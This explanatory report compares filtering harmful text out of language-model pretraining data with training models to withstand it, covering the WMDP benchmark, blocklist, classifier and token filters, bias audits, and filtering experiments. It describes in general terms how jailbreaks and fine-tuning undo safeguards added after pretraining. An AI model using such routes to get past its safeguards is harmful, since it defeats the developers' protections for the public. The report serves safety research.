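# Filtering Harmful Training Data or Training Models to Withstand It

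## What are the two strategies, and what harms do they address?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text could do harm, such as a laboratory method that would help someone make a pathogen, a guide to breaking into computer networks, or pages of racist abuse. A developer who does not want such material to shape a model can use one of two strategies or combine them. Data filtering removes or masks the material before the model learns from it. The other strategy keeps the material and trains the model not to reproduce it or act on it. If that training works, the model has robustness after exposure.

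### Where each strategy acts

Developers build a language model in stages. They first collect text and clean it, which includes removing duplicates and low-quality pages. The next and longest stage is pretraining. The model receives the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve slightly. Researchers track progress using the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a broad range of information and can continue almost any text but does not yet behave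 like an assistant.

In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers, reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they do not. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. An attacker might use the same method to train a model on the material its developer withheld.

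Filtering removes harmful data before pretraining begins. Models learn to withstand harmful data mostly in post-training, although some methods label harmful text during pretraining so that the model learns to associate the content with the label. The developers of Beam, a recent model, used both strategies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexually explicit content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. The developers then gave one copy of the pretrained model safety training and combined it with a copy trained for general ability. They left filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

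### The case for each

The argument for filtering is that a model cannot misuse knowledge it never learned. Post-training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so people can still get at it with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that models acquire capabilities more or less indiscriminately during pretraining, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of earlier studies that support this, in which attackers undid safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred fine-tuning steps (a step is one update of the parameters), and often far fewer. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned,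 so an attacker would first have to teach the model the subject, which takes good data.

The opposing argument is that a model cannot assess requests about material missing from its training data. People seeking help with a poison seldom say so, and a model trained without information about poisons may fail to detect the purpose of their questions. Rathi and Radford, who defend filtering, grant that it is natural to want to train a model on dangerous material and then train it how to respond. They also grant that developers still want to control what a model does when someone raises a forbidden subject, rather than leave its output unpredictable.

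A second argument for leaving the text in is that a filter also removes useful knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that in fields with both good and bad uses, hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a list of keywords cannot separate them. The virology that would help an attacker also helps someone designing a vaccine. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, make the same point about computer security, where removing knowledge from a model may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They were writing about unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, but the concern applies equally to filtering.

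The dispute is therefore over whether safeguards added after a model has trained on harmful text can withstand a determined attack, and whether a filter can remove that text without also removing useful material. Both are empirical questions, and the answers depend on the kind of text, because different kinds are harmful in different ways.

### Dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour

Hazardous knowledge consists of facts or skills that could help someone do serious harm, though many also have legitimate uses. One example is a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Such information has to be exact, because the procedure fails if the quantities or the order of steps are wrong, and it appears in a small number of documents. A model that never saw those documents will have trouble supplying their contents, though a very capable one might work out some of them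 from related science.

A model trained on an abusive forum learns hardly any facts that anyone would want to keep secret. It learns a manner of speaking and some likelihood of using it. This is a propensity, which is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model can still put together an insult if the forum is removed from its training data, because the same words appear in novels, news reports and court records. Deception is also a propensity, and so is imitating misbehaving AI systems, which a model might learn to do from fiction about them.

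Models can also show bad propensities without anyone trying to elicit them. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had five language models continue them. For openings that an automated detector rated as harmless, the chance that a model would produce something toxic at least once in 25 attempts ranged from 44% to 60%. The researchers then continued the pretraining of one model, GPT-2, on non-toxic text only, and this chance fell from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic text instead raised it to 77%. The training data clearly affects toxicity, but GPT-2 had already been trained on some abusive text before the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about how a model that had never seen such text would behave.

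O'Brien and colleagues use the distinction between knowledge and propensities to explain conflicting results. Their own filtering of biology text produced models that still lacked the filtered knowledge under attack. Two other groups filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the data, while exposure helps with propensities, which need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford add a reason why recognition might differ too. After medical text has been removed from the training data, a model can spot medical questions just by telling unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder to spot because the same words appear many times in other settings in the training data,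 so the model has to judge how someone is using them.

To give a harmful answer, a model must often both contain the relevant knowledge and comply with the request. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data targets the first condition and refusal training targets the second, which is one reason the two strategies are less opposed than they look.

Research on filtering first addressed propensities. Gehman and colleagues found offensive and unreliable text in the web collections used to train GPT-2 and similar models, and called for better selection of pretraining data. Within about a year, other groups reported that simple filters removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups, reduced the diversity of the data, and left models worse at the language those groups use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*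 (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reviews these findings. In 2025, researchers turned to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ran experiments on biology, and the AI company Anthropic did similar work on weapons-related material. Filtering has since become the usual safeguard for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

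### Closed and open-weight models

How much the training data matters also depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's interface. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer can therefore change the model, limit access to it, take it offline and monitor how each customer uses it. The developer can also add safeguards around the model, such as a second program that reads each question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. An open-weight model is a file of parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, retrain and pass on, and nobody can recall it once it is released.

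The owner therefore controls the safeguards only when the model is closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily switch off external filters. So any protection has to be in the model's parameters and survive attempts to change them. Researchers call this tamper resistance and measure it by how much retraining it takes to undo a safeguard. The Singapore document, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls careful filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", but adds that nobody yet understands which kinds of capability the method works for. The problem is urgent because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only an estimated 3 to 12 months.

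The case for filtering is weaker for closed models, but some jailbreaks get past every monitor, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, which an attacker could use to restore the filtered knowledge. A closed developer can also serve different models to different people. Rathi and Radford imagine a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which everyone gets the same filtered model but trusted users also get a database of the missing material. This would work because a filtered model can still use information it is given, though that also means an attacker could supply the missing material.

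### Proxy domains and the WMDP benchmark

Experiments on filtering need a forget domain, the subject a developer wants the model to be bad at, and a retain domain, the subjects it should stay good at. For the forget domain, researchers often use a proxy, a harmless or less harmful subject that stands in for a dangerous one such as bioweapons. Small research models do so poorly on questions about bioweapons that filtering makes no visible difference, and a test made of dangerous facts would help people trying to build such weapons.

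Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge because even modest models learn some of it. Biology is a demanding retain domain because it is so close to medicine that a clumsy filter will damage it. They measured the loss on medical articles, where they wanted it high, and on biology papers and articles from unrelated fields, where they wanted it low. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use medical knowledge in the same way in *DETER*. But medicine is a huge subject that runs through ordinary web text, so a filter that works on it may do better or worse on a narrow specialism with a few hundred key documents.

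Researchers commonly test for knowledge nearer to the real danger with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The first version had 4,157 questions; the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues aimed for questions more hazardous than textbook biology but less hazardous than instructions for a weapon. Each question concerns a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, research on making viruses more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones.

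Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, which scored 65.5% on the biology questions. By this estimate, it could answer about 54% of them without guessing. After unlearning, its score fell to 29.3% and the estimate fell to about 6%.

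A score near 25% means that the model shows no usable knowledge of the material when asked in this format. It does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since a model may hold information that its answers do not reveal. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may know the facts but still lack the reasoning to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. To check the proxy, they compared scores on the public questions with scores on 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on both sets, before and after unlearning, which supports the proxy, though two models are a small sample.

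The multiple-choice format also lets a model score above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which the formula above converts to knowing 28% of the subject. So they built two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures how likely the model finds each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

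## How is harmful text found and removed from training data?

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers use software to filter it. The web text that O'Brien and colleagues used for *Deep Ignorance* came to about 410 million documents. Developers define what they want to remove, collect examples of it, and use the examples to build a filter that takes little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. The simplest filter is a single classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic used one to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, which it could adjust to trade safety against usefulness. Other filters work in several stages, or remove single tokens instead of whole documents.

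### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove the knowledge behind the WMDP biology questions. It uses a list of forbidden terms as well as a classifier, because searching for words takes almost no compute, while running a classifier on every document takes more. For examples, they used two collections that the makers of WMDP had assembled, one of 24,453 papers containing the unwanted knowledge and one of 66,360 papers on general biology.

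To make the blocklist, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the unwanted papers, choosing terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then dropped terms that the model judged irrelevant to biological risk when considered on their own. To remove terms too common in general biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the unwanted papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some clearly refer to dangerous viruses, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others are common laboratory terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that biologists use as a marker.

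A document stays in the corpus if it contains fewer than two of these terms. This rule cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and left about 34.5 million that needed further review.

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter model used to analyse text rather than write it. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Their original examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and scores each chunk between 0 and 1. The filter removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold is so low that the filter removes many documents the classifier rates as probably harmless, which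 fits the researchers' stated preference for removing too much over too little.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with three sentences. One about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it stays in the training data. Another, which advises covering a cough, mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, which clears it. The third begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen. It also goes to the classifier, which rejects it.

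The researchers tested two main versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and deletes everything it catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on better and more specialised text. The weak filter treats the main pretraining data in the same way but adds the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the blocklist had caught. The researchers replaced deleted documents with cleared ones to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

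Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took another 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of the training total. The weak filter took 0.61%. Generating the rewritten examples, which a developer has to do only once, accounted for half of the 0.83%. Running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25%. These figures leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation by comparison. The percentage should shrink for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with model size.

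### Precision, recall and rare text

A filter can fail by missing hazardous text (a false negative) or by removing harmless text (a false positive). Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the text it catches that really is hazardous. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines a filter's recall and precision. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that does badly on either measure scores low. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, which gives an F1 of 0.73. When they added labelled web documents to the test, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

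Both tests flatter the blocklist, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. On the open web the proportion is far smaller, and precision falls with it. If *p* is the share of text that is hazardous, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless text that the filter removes), then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 1 billion, are hazardous, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The filter removes 950 million hazardous tokens and leaves 50 million, about as much text as 8,000 scientific papers. It also removes 2% of the 999 billion harmless tokens, or about 20 billion. Its precision is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98), or about 4.5%, which means it removes about 21 harmless tokens for every hazardous one.

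Better recall would hardly change that ratio. At 99% recall, only 10 million hazardous tokens would remain, but precision would still be below 5%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%, which is the reason to have a classifier check the text a blocklist flags.

Low precision can be tolerable, since the filter in this example still keeps 98% of the harmless text. A developer would barely notice the 2% loss if it were spread evenly across the web. But false positives tend to cluster in subjects close to the hazardous one, so the filter could remove a large part of immunology.

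O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision or recall on their real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Instead, they looked at random samples of what the filter had removed. Many were biomedical papers, as intended. But the weak filter, which includes the classifier, had also removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes, and the researchers concluded that their false-positive rate was likely high. Even so, they came to see filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much, since deleting about a tenth of the data had little effect on most of their general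 benchmarks.

### Filtering individual tokens

Filtering by document is imprecise because the filter has to keep or delete a whole cookery page even if only one paragraph discusses food poisoning. Rathi and Radford measured how often medical text, their proxy for harmful knowledge, is mixed with other text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing them would also have deleted the non-medical half.

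Models can also learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training data. A document filter would have to delete a great many English pages to remove those phrases.

They therefore filtered single tokens, which required a classifier trained on labelled tokens. They counted diagnoses, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, mostly following the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. No text with such labels existed, so they created a labelled set using a sparse autoencoder, a tool from research on the inner workings of language models.

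Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and the matching *f* is its strength for the current token. Training brings the sum close to *x* while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Because only a few directions are active at a time, each one tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as the names of drugs. Researchers call these directions features and find out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

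Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, which other researchers had trained on Google's model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another decided which descriptions were medical. After the researchers had discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. They then labelled text in two steps:

- A token is medical if at least two of the 600 features are unusually strong on it, meaning four standard deviations or more above their average.
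- A token next to a medical one is also medical if at least one of the features is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens qualify.

They required two features because some are so broad that they cover any reference to health, and because the automatic descriptions are sometimes wrong. The spreading step captures whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" may be the only word that strongly activates medical features, but all three words are part of the instruction.

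Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens from 128,000 documents. The classifier needed context from both sides of each token. The word "virus", for example, may refer to a pathogen or a malicious program, and the words that settle which may come later in the sentence, while an ordinary language model uses only the words that come before. They therefore trained one small model to read from left to right and another to read from right to left, then joined the two models' activations for each token. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these activations to calculate the probability that the token is medical.

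The final classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages and 0.856 on a mixture made up mostly of academic papers. An early version with 122 million total parameters scored 0.880 on the web pages, while the researchers got 0.812 from ModernBERT-Large, a model three times the size. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy, so the classifier's true accuracy is uncertain. A version that judged whole documents scored higher, at 0.941, but it isn't necessarily a better filter, because its task is easier and even correctly deleting a page also removes the page's harmless sentences.

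A developer can treat the flagged tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the text stays as it is, but the model gets no training signal for predicting flagged tokens. The loss for a passage becomes

*L* = −Σ (1 − *m*ₜ) log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *m*ₜ is 1 if token *x*ₜ is flagged and 0 otherwise. The flagged terms drop out of the sum, so the model never practises producing them. It still reads them as context for later tokens, which keeps the passage coherent but may allow it to learn something about what they mean.

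Token removal also masks the loss on flagged tokens, but replaces each one with a placeholder. In "the nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", the model would see three placeholders between "will" and "before". It learns nothing from the hidden words, but has to predict the words that follow without seeing them.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data filtered by each method, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medicine, the forget domain, and biology, the retain domain. Among models with the same medical loss, those trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss, probably because token filtering keeps the harmless half of the flagged documents. The advantage might be smaller for a narrow specialism, where most of each relevant document is hazardous.

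### Imperfect labels and strict thresholds

To find out how much classification errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their token classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a share *r* of its decisions raised the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78*r*, so flipping one in ten gave an error rate of about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data, and measured the filter's effectiveness by estimating how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss.

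The gap narrowed quickly with the first additional errors and then levelled off. A small drop in accuracy therefore weakens a good filter more than a poor one. In a separate experiment, starting the filter only after the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective.

Random flips are an imperfect model of real mistakes. They leave isolated medical tokens scattered through the corpus, whereas a real classifier might miss a whole topic that was absent from its examples and leave in complete documents about it. Glarou and Jaggi, who also filtered medical text, did not vary their classifier's quality and list missed subdomains as an open question.

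A developer who cannot make a classifier more accurate can lower its threshold so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious, which raises recall but lowers precision. Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking and found that, in large enough models, stricter filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. They explain that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn other subjects from what remains. At any given size, though, stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything else. The approach therefore suits a developer with spare computing power better than one already short of good text.

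Rough labels were less of a problem. Instead of using the autoencoder, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and their filters still worked, though their disadvantage grew with the size of the model. In another test, a very weak classifier built on a model of 13 million parameters supplied the labels for a stronger one. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one at judging tokens, but less accurate at judging whole documents.

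That result matters because a company building the world's most capable model has no better model to label its training data, although it can use its previous one. By contrast, far more capable models labelled the training data for Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters.

A more basic limitation is that these classifiers detect text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model good at it. Some influential passages may contain no medical or biological terms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes among its open questions how far models can acquire dangerous abilities from innocuous data and how filtering could extend to more languages. O'Brien and colleagues encountered a small example of the language problem when their classifier, trained only on English, removed a set of French translation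 exercises that included a sentence on drought monitoring.

### What harm filters remove by mistake

Many developers also filter for abuse, hatred and sexual content, where a word's meaning depends even more on its context. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of medical writing about self-harm, which keyword filters fail to distinguish from text that encourages it. Such errors affect some people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whose names common filters remove.

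The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used software to find people's names and match them with Wikidata, a public database that records details such as gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, two thirds of them referring to Western men. The researchers divided the people into four groups by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, then ran seven filters on the text. Two filters are word lists. The Shutterstock list contains mainly sexual terms, and HateBase contains racist and misogynist ones. Three are classifiers for toxic language. The last two are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended.

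The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
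| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The FastText classifier removed three times as large a share of mentions for Western women as for Western men, but with Perspective the difference was negligible. Men lost more under the quality filters, but these filters are poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version discarded 15% of all sentences yet kept more than 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

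The filters also flag different text as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Some matches are plainly wrong, such as "married to", which was one of the five most common HateBase entries in the samples.

Part of the gap in removal comes from filters removing the sexual content they were designed to remove, so the gap alone does not prove that the filters were wrong. Among the Western women whose mentions were filtered out, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples as a whole. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and does not measure how filters treat text that refers to a group without naming anyone.

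A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), partly filled these gaps by looking for words describing gender and origin as well as names. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about fictional characters that mentioned the activist Sylvia Rivera and used the words "dyke" and "drag queen". The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and two students are a narrow panel, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for the web as a whole.

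The audit also compared how the filters treat different groups, using sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, against 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. HateBase caught a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of the others, because its list lacks the relevant vocabulary. Because the comparison includes only flagged sentences, it identifies which filter is responsible for the difference but doesn't measure how much more text about transgender people is removed overall.

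The filters also miss a good deal of abuse. Stranisci and colleagues ran a separate safety model on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and it marked 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning. Safety models make mistakes too, so some of these may be harmless.

Outsiders can run such audits only on filters that developers publish. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe filtering in general terms and leave out the code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

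## Does filtering leave a model ignorant?

A model may still know something about a subject after developers remove text about it from the training data, because filters miss some documents and texts on related subjects contain some of the same information. To measure what remains, researchers train one model on the full corpus and an otherwise identical model on a filtered version, then give both the same tests. Whether someone can later restore the knowledge by retraining the model or supplying documents is a separate question.

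### Biology questions

O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which made up the annealing phase. The training was identical apart from the filtering, so the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the filter. The exact scores are on the download page for the unfiltered model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, published by EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the project.

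The researchers trained the models only until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. Part of that score came from shortcuts, so they relied on their two stricter tests, the multiple-choice set without the easily guessed questions and the cloze test, which rates each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

The table gives the results in percent. The strong filter deletes everything the blocklist catches, while the weak filter uses a classifier to keep some of those documents during annealing.

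| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues say in their summary that their best filters brought the score on dangerous biology close to chance. The cloze results support this, but the multiple-choice results do not. On the 1,076 cloze questions, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither filtered model is clearly different from one that guesses. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, a score of 34% is more than five standard errors above chance. After correcting for guessing, the estimated share of multiple-choice questions a model could answer without guessing was about 24% for the unfiltered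 model and 12% to 14% for the filtered ones. On the cloze test, the estimate fell from 15% to 2% with the weak filter and to zero with the strong one.

The multiple-choice test probably overstates what the filtered models know. When the researchers trained filtered models further on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false, the models' scores often went up. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the extra training made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. The cloze test probably understates what the models know, because it is so hard that even the unfiltered model scored only 36%, which leaves little room to detect partial knowledge. The filters therefore removed somewhere between two fifths and nearly all of the knowledge that the tests can measure.

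Two other results are evidence that the filter caused the drop. The loosest filter tested left more knowledge in place, with scores of 38.0% on multiple choice and 29.4% on cloze. The researchers also had Claude write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of unwanted papers, and the filtered models scored close to chance on these without seeing the abstracts.

However, low scores do not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The researchers took the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology text, and suppressed its biology knowledge after training. It then scored 27.4% on multiple choice and 24.4% on cloze, as low as the filtered models or lower. Researchers can distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge only by trying to restore it.

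The other four tests check for damage to general ability. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of a description. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter hardly lowered any of the four scores, and their average rose by 1.8 points. Nearly all of that rise came from LAMBADA, which is an unstable measure here, since the unfiltered model's score on it fell from 63% to 47% during annealing.

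An overall MMLU score can also hide damage to biology, the subject most at risk. Four of the 57 subjects are biological, so if every subject counted equally, losing 10 points in each of the four would lower the overall score by 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored school and college biology separately. They describe the effects on all their general tests as minor. Replacing deleted documents with harmless scientific ones may have helped limit these effects.

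### Anthropic's study of weapons knowledge

Anthropic tested filtering on a wider range of dangerous material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) first compared six ways to recognise such text. The one that needs the least compute counts the names of dangerous things in a document. A more compute-intensive one prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the document breaks a set of written rules. Another uses a "canary" model trained on harmful text. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles that harmful text.

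The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used Claude's answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones. Sonnet with written rules did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they built three filters around the small model. One used it alone, one added the list of names, and one added Sonnet as a second step.

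Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on the filtered data. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Sonnet made the filter useless, because the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. A high F1 on artificial examples is therefore poor evidence that a filter will keep a model ignorant, and only pretraining a model on the filtered data can show whether it does.

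The small model alone gave the best filter. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

Two thirds of the advantage over guessing therefore remained. The share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to 8%. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter reduced the advantage on multiple choice by 50% and their strong filter reduced it by 42%, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear from their summaries. Some of the remaining score in both studies may come from shortcuts in the questions, which filtering the training data cannot remove.

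To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues measured how well the models predicted prose and computer code, and tested them on mathematics, MMLU, and the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU. Performance did not fall significantly on any of these at the chosen threshold. Stricter thresholds lowered chemistry and biology scores most, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a trend. The researchers picked the threshold after seeing the results for different settings, which may make filtering look slightly better than it is. They described the size of the models only as "medium".

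### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI reported a result that seems to contradict both studies. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data by about half. It had also filtered the data for weapons-related material, reusing filters built for GPT-4o.

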